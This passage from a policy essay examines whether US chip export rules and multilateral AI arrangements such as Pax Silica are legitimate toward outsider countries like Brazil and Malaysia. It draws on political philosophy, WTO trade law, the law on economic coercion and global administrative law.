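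However, broad negotiations are sometimes quick. Trager and colleagues note that 52 governments negotiated the Chicago Convention, the basis of international aviation law, in about a month in late 1944, though many negotiations take much longer, particularly when groups of countries want different things, as they do on AI. Urgency is therefore a good reason for a few states to start without the others, but not to keep them out for years. The United States has controlled exports of AI chips since October 2022 and has still not published a standard that importing countries helped to write.

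Another premise is that no state owes another its chips. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick, a firm defender of property rights, argued that the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, because his ownership leaves others worse off than if nobody had owned it. But he thought a researcher who invents a drug may refuse to sell it, since others are no worse off than before the invention. AI chips are much more like the drug than the water hole.

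The comparison fits the United States imperfectly, though, because the United States also restricts exports of chips that Taiwanese engineers make with Dutch machines. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have also promised not to restrict exports by licence except on certain grounds. As a member, Brazil has a right to have that promise kept, even if it has no right to a supply of chips.

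Finally, defenders can say that outsiders remain free to refuse. Kazakhstan joined both the American and the Chinese initiatives and has so far stayed in both. Whether other countries have the same freedom depends on what they would lose by using it.

### The case against

David Hume rejected a similar argument in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). Some philosophers held that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. Hume replied that this is like saying a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea.

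Many countries depend on foreign compute almost as heavily. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered GPUs. China and the United States together had 49 GPU regions, and the rest of the world had 52. A government that has no local GPUs and can't afford to buy them has to rent them abroad on whatever terms it can get.

But Malaysia invited the data centres in, unlike Hume's sleeper, who did not choose to board the ship. In the bank CIMB's worst case, the American restrictions would have reduced growth only slightly, so refusing to cooperate would probably have hurt Malaysia's economy without ruining it. The objection is much stronger for poor countries that rent everything they use for AI. It will also get stronger for other countries as their hospitals and tax offices come to rely on AI, so a country that could refuse without severe harm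 in 2026 may be unable to by 2030.

Another objection is that the people affected had no say in the agreements. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that everyone whose interests a decision may affect should have a say in it, and accepted that this would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. Few people would go that far. American interest rates affect Chileans, but hardly anyone thinks Chileans should vote at the Federal Reserve.

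Under a narrower principle, people are entitled to a say in a decision only if it subjects them to commands backed by penalties. Outsiders have no claim against Pax Silica, because its declarations contain no such commands. They do have one against the November 2026 rule, which makes Chilean data centres answer to BIS or risk losing their next shipment. A drafting state could reply that Chileans deserve a hearing rather than a vote, but BIS gives the Chilean government only the right to submit a comment.

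Outsiders also know things that drafters need. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, note that countries such as India could host supercomputers used to train a dangerous model, or developers who adapt an open one. If so, a safety regime needs those countries' willing cooperation. Abungu and colleagues also observe that developing countries have changed multilateral rules before, for example by insisting that public health should come before patents.

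Legislatures in the drafting states had little say either. The European Parliament never voted on Pax Silica, and BIS regulated remote access to chips while a bill to authorise such controls was still before Congress. Congress gave BIS wide powers in 2018 and can take them back, which is a fair defence to Americans but not to people in other countries, whom Congress does not represent. Congress might also have written a harsher rule. Even so, a vote would have helped foreign governments, because they could have followed a public debate and lobbied before the rule took effect.

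Suppliers' commercial interests are harder to excuse. The licence requirement that BIS imposed on the five countries in November exempts companies with American headquarters but not their local competitors. The exemption can be defended on security grounds, because American authorities can punish an American company more easily than a Brazilian one. Suppliers also do not always want tighter rules. Nvidia loses sales to every restriction, and its lobbying helped end the AI Diffusion Framework.

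A useful test is whether a government with no AI companies of its own would have written the same clause. Such a government might well have limited how much compute restricted companies can rent, but it would probably have exempted any operator that accepted inspections, whatever its nationality.

### Binding rules in the Global South

A drafting state might also reply that outsiders can write their own AI laws, and that its rules only fill the gap until they do. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries on evidence up to 30 September 2025. Each case it counted was one country's official framework covering one of 17 topics, such as children's rights or public purchasing. In the Global South (defined in the report as the economies the United Nations classes as developing), 22% of cases had binding force, compared with 58% in the Global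 North.

The average Global South country covered 4.7 of the 17 topics and had a binding rule on only about one (4.7 × 0.22). The average Global North country had binding rules on more than six (11.1 × 0.58). Adams and colleagues add that most of the 98 Global South countries in the Index have only non-binding frameworks. The group includes China and Singapore, so the figures for poorer countries may well be lower.

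The exceptions Adams and colleagues describe are Peru, the Kyrgyz Republic and Ethiopia. Peru bans manipulative uses of AI and requires human rights assessments for high-risk systems. The other two give people a right to contest certain automated decisions.

In a foreword to the Index, Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, blames weak bargaining power, not a lack of legal skill: "the right to regulate means little when infrastructure, standards, models, and capital sit elsewhere". That is plausible, though Peru also depends on foreign technology and still passed its law. These laws also deal mostly with harms other than the ones that worry Washington. A country could protect its citizens from automated decisions and still have no rule on chip smuggling or very large training runs.

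Adams and colleagues also found credible evidence that governments in 35 countries had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to human rights or democracy. More than half of the cases involved mass biometric surveillance. Six of the seven founders of Pax Silica, all except Singapore, are among the 35. Researchers find such evidence more easily in open countries, so the list is a poor guide to which governments behave worst. But it gives outsiders a reason to doubt that the founders are well placed to judge who can be trusted with AI.

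### What trade law offers an outsider

Brazil could take the chip rule to the WTO. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) generally forbids members to restrict exports through licensing, and Article I requires them to treat every member as well as they treat any other. A Brazilian buyer now needs a licence that a Chilean buyer does not, so Brazil has an argument under both articles.

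The United States would rely on Article XXI, which lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. These include war "or other emergency in international relations" and trade that supplies a military establishment. Washington maintains that each member decides for itself when the exception applies. WTO panels have disagreed. They give governments wide freedom to judge what is necessary, but examine for themselves whether those circumstances exist.

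| Dispute | Year of ruling | Situation that the government relied on | Panel's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine against Russia, over transit routes | 2019 | Conflict between the two countries | Exception applied |
| Qatar against Saudi Arabia, over television piracy | 2020 | Saudi Arabia had cut relations with Qatar | Applied to some measures, but not to the refusal to prosecute the pirates |
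| China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey against the United States, over metal tariffs | 2022 | Worldwide overcapacity in steel and aluminium | Exception did not apply |
| Hong Kong against the United States, over origin labels | 2022 | China's erosion of Hong Kong's autonomy | Exception did not apply |

A panel might well accept the exception for chips going to the Chinese military. It would be harder to persuade that relations with Brazil, or the risk of a Brazilian bank's chips reaching China, amount to an emergency. Brazil would therefore have a reasonable chance on the merits.

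Winning a WTO case would probably change little. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses can still appeal, which leaves the ruling without legal effect. The United States did this after the four metals cases and the Hong Kong case. China filed a complaint about American chip controls in December 2022, and it has not led to a ruling.

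The safety proposals would rest on different articles. Trager and colleagues argue that their trade restrictions would fit WTO law, partly because members may take measures necessary to protect life and health. To decide whether a measure is necessary, panels weigh the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues expect restrictions based on internationally agreed standards to pass this test if they are effective. Members could hardly make that argument for standards that three or four exporters had written for everyone.

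The closest precedent is the dispute over a United States ban in the 1990s on shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against how officials had applied it. They had negotiated seriously with some countries and not others, in effect required foreign governments to copy the American programme, and given refused countries no hearing, written reasons or means of review. The United States corrected these faults, accepted foreign programmes that were comparably effective, and won the follow-up case in 2001.

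A certification scheme for AI could be lawful if it gave outsiders a fair procedure. But the security exception does not require this, so a government can avoid the duty by justifying its rule on grounds of security instead of safety. It then has to show that one of the circumstances listed in the exception exists, which might be difficult in the case of Brazil.

Purchasing rules give outsiders less protection. The GATT largely exempts what governments buy for their own use. The WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement forbids discrimination and entitles suppliers to an independent review, but it protects only suppliers from countries that have joined, and only for the contracts that each party lists. It also has a security exception. A Singaporean company might use the agreement to challenge the proposed clause limiting American contractors to American AI, but Kenyan and Vietnamese companies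 could not, because their countries have not joined.

### The law on economic coercion

Outside trade law, the International Court of Justice gave the standard answer in 1986, when it ruled on American measures against Nicaragua, including a trade embargo, an end to aid and a cut in the quota for Nicaraguan sugar. The court held that a state need not go on trading with another unless it has promised to, and that the measures did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. But it found that the embargo violated a 1956 treaty between the two countries. An importer with a written supply agreement is therefore in a much stronger legal position than one that can only complain of coercion.

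In 1970 the United Nations General Assembly declared that no state may use economic measures to coerce another into giving up its sovereign rights. Governments have never agreed on where ordinary pressure ends and coercion begins, so the declaration has been of little practical use.

Since December 2023 the European Union has had a remedy of its own, the Anti-Coercion Instrument. It allows the EU to impose trade restrictions on a country that uses trade or investment measures to force a policy choice on the EU or one of its members. If Congress passed the MATCH Act, which sets a deadline for the Netherlands to copy American controls, the EU would have a plausible case for using the instrument. Because the instrument works by threatening retaliation, it depends on the size of the EU's market of 450 million people, and the same law would deter far less if a smaller economy such as Thailand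 passed it.

### Notice, reasons, review and a seat

Some legal scholars look for a remedy in the procedures that domestic agencies already follow. In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005), Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart observed that much regulation now comes from international bodies, informal networks of officials and national agencies whose decisions affect other countries. They argued that such regulators should meet standards of transparency, participation, reasoned decision-making, legality and review. These standards do not require a world parliament or the consent of every state, so they suit rules that bind countries that never signed them.

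Courts have sometimes enforced such standards. The United Nations Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected financiers of terrorism in 2001, and the EU froze his assets. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because nobody had told him the evidence or given him a hearing. The following year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list, and it removed Kadi in 2012.

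American law gives no court the same power over BIS's export decisions. But if a foreign government copies an American list into its own law, the list may be open to challenge in that country's courts. If Malaysia required its data centres to refuse service to companies that BIS has blacklisted, one of those companies could at least try to sue there.

The table applies four of these standards to arrangements that now affect outsiders.

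| Arrangement | Notice before it takes effect | Reasons | Review | Seat for outsiders in drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS licence decisions | Applicants can respond before a refusal | Yes, as far as security allows | Appeal within BIS | None |
| BIS licence rules for whole countries | Four days in November 2026, with comments afterwards | General explanation, with no score or checklist | None for governments | None |
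| June 2026 letter on Anthropic's models | About 90 minutes, to Anthropic alone | None addressed to foreign users | None for foreign users | None |
| Pax Silica declarations | No public draft | Not applicable, since they decide no cases | None | None for later signatories, though working groups may offer some |
| United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Public meetings | Not applicable | None | Every member state, but no power over chips |

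BIS gives companies a fairly proper procedure and governments almost none. It could easily narrow this gap by publishing what it expects of Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, as it already does for countries that want an equivalence exemption on chipmaking equipment. It could also give written reasons when a country meets those expectations and still needs a licence. Natorski's account of multilateralism relies on the political scientist John Ruggie's classic definition, in which states coordinate under general principles that apply to a whole class of cases. BIS's stated reasons for promoting the United Arab Emirates fit no such principle, and these changes would help address that.

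A seat in drafting is much harder to get, because the drafting states would have to give up some control. Trager and colleagues would reserve places on the board of their proposed organisation for states without advanced AI industries as well as for states with them. Gomes wants a multilateral body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, parties outside the Executive Council could join its debates by invitation but could vote only if the council admitted them as members.

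Governments have once built a legitimate regime that restricted trade with outsiders. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that did not join. Only 24 states and the European Community signed it at first, and China and India stayed out because they objected to its terms. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to help developing countries replace the chemicals, and gave developing and developed countries equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol.

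China and India had leverage because they could have produced the chemicals in enormous quantities themselves. The countries that now need American licences cannot yet do that with AI chips.
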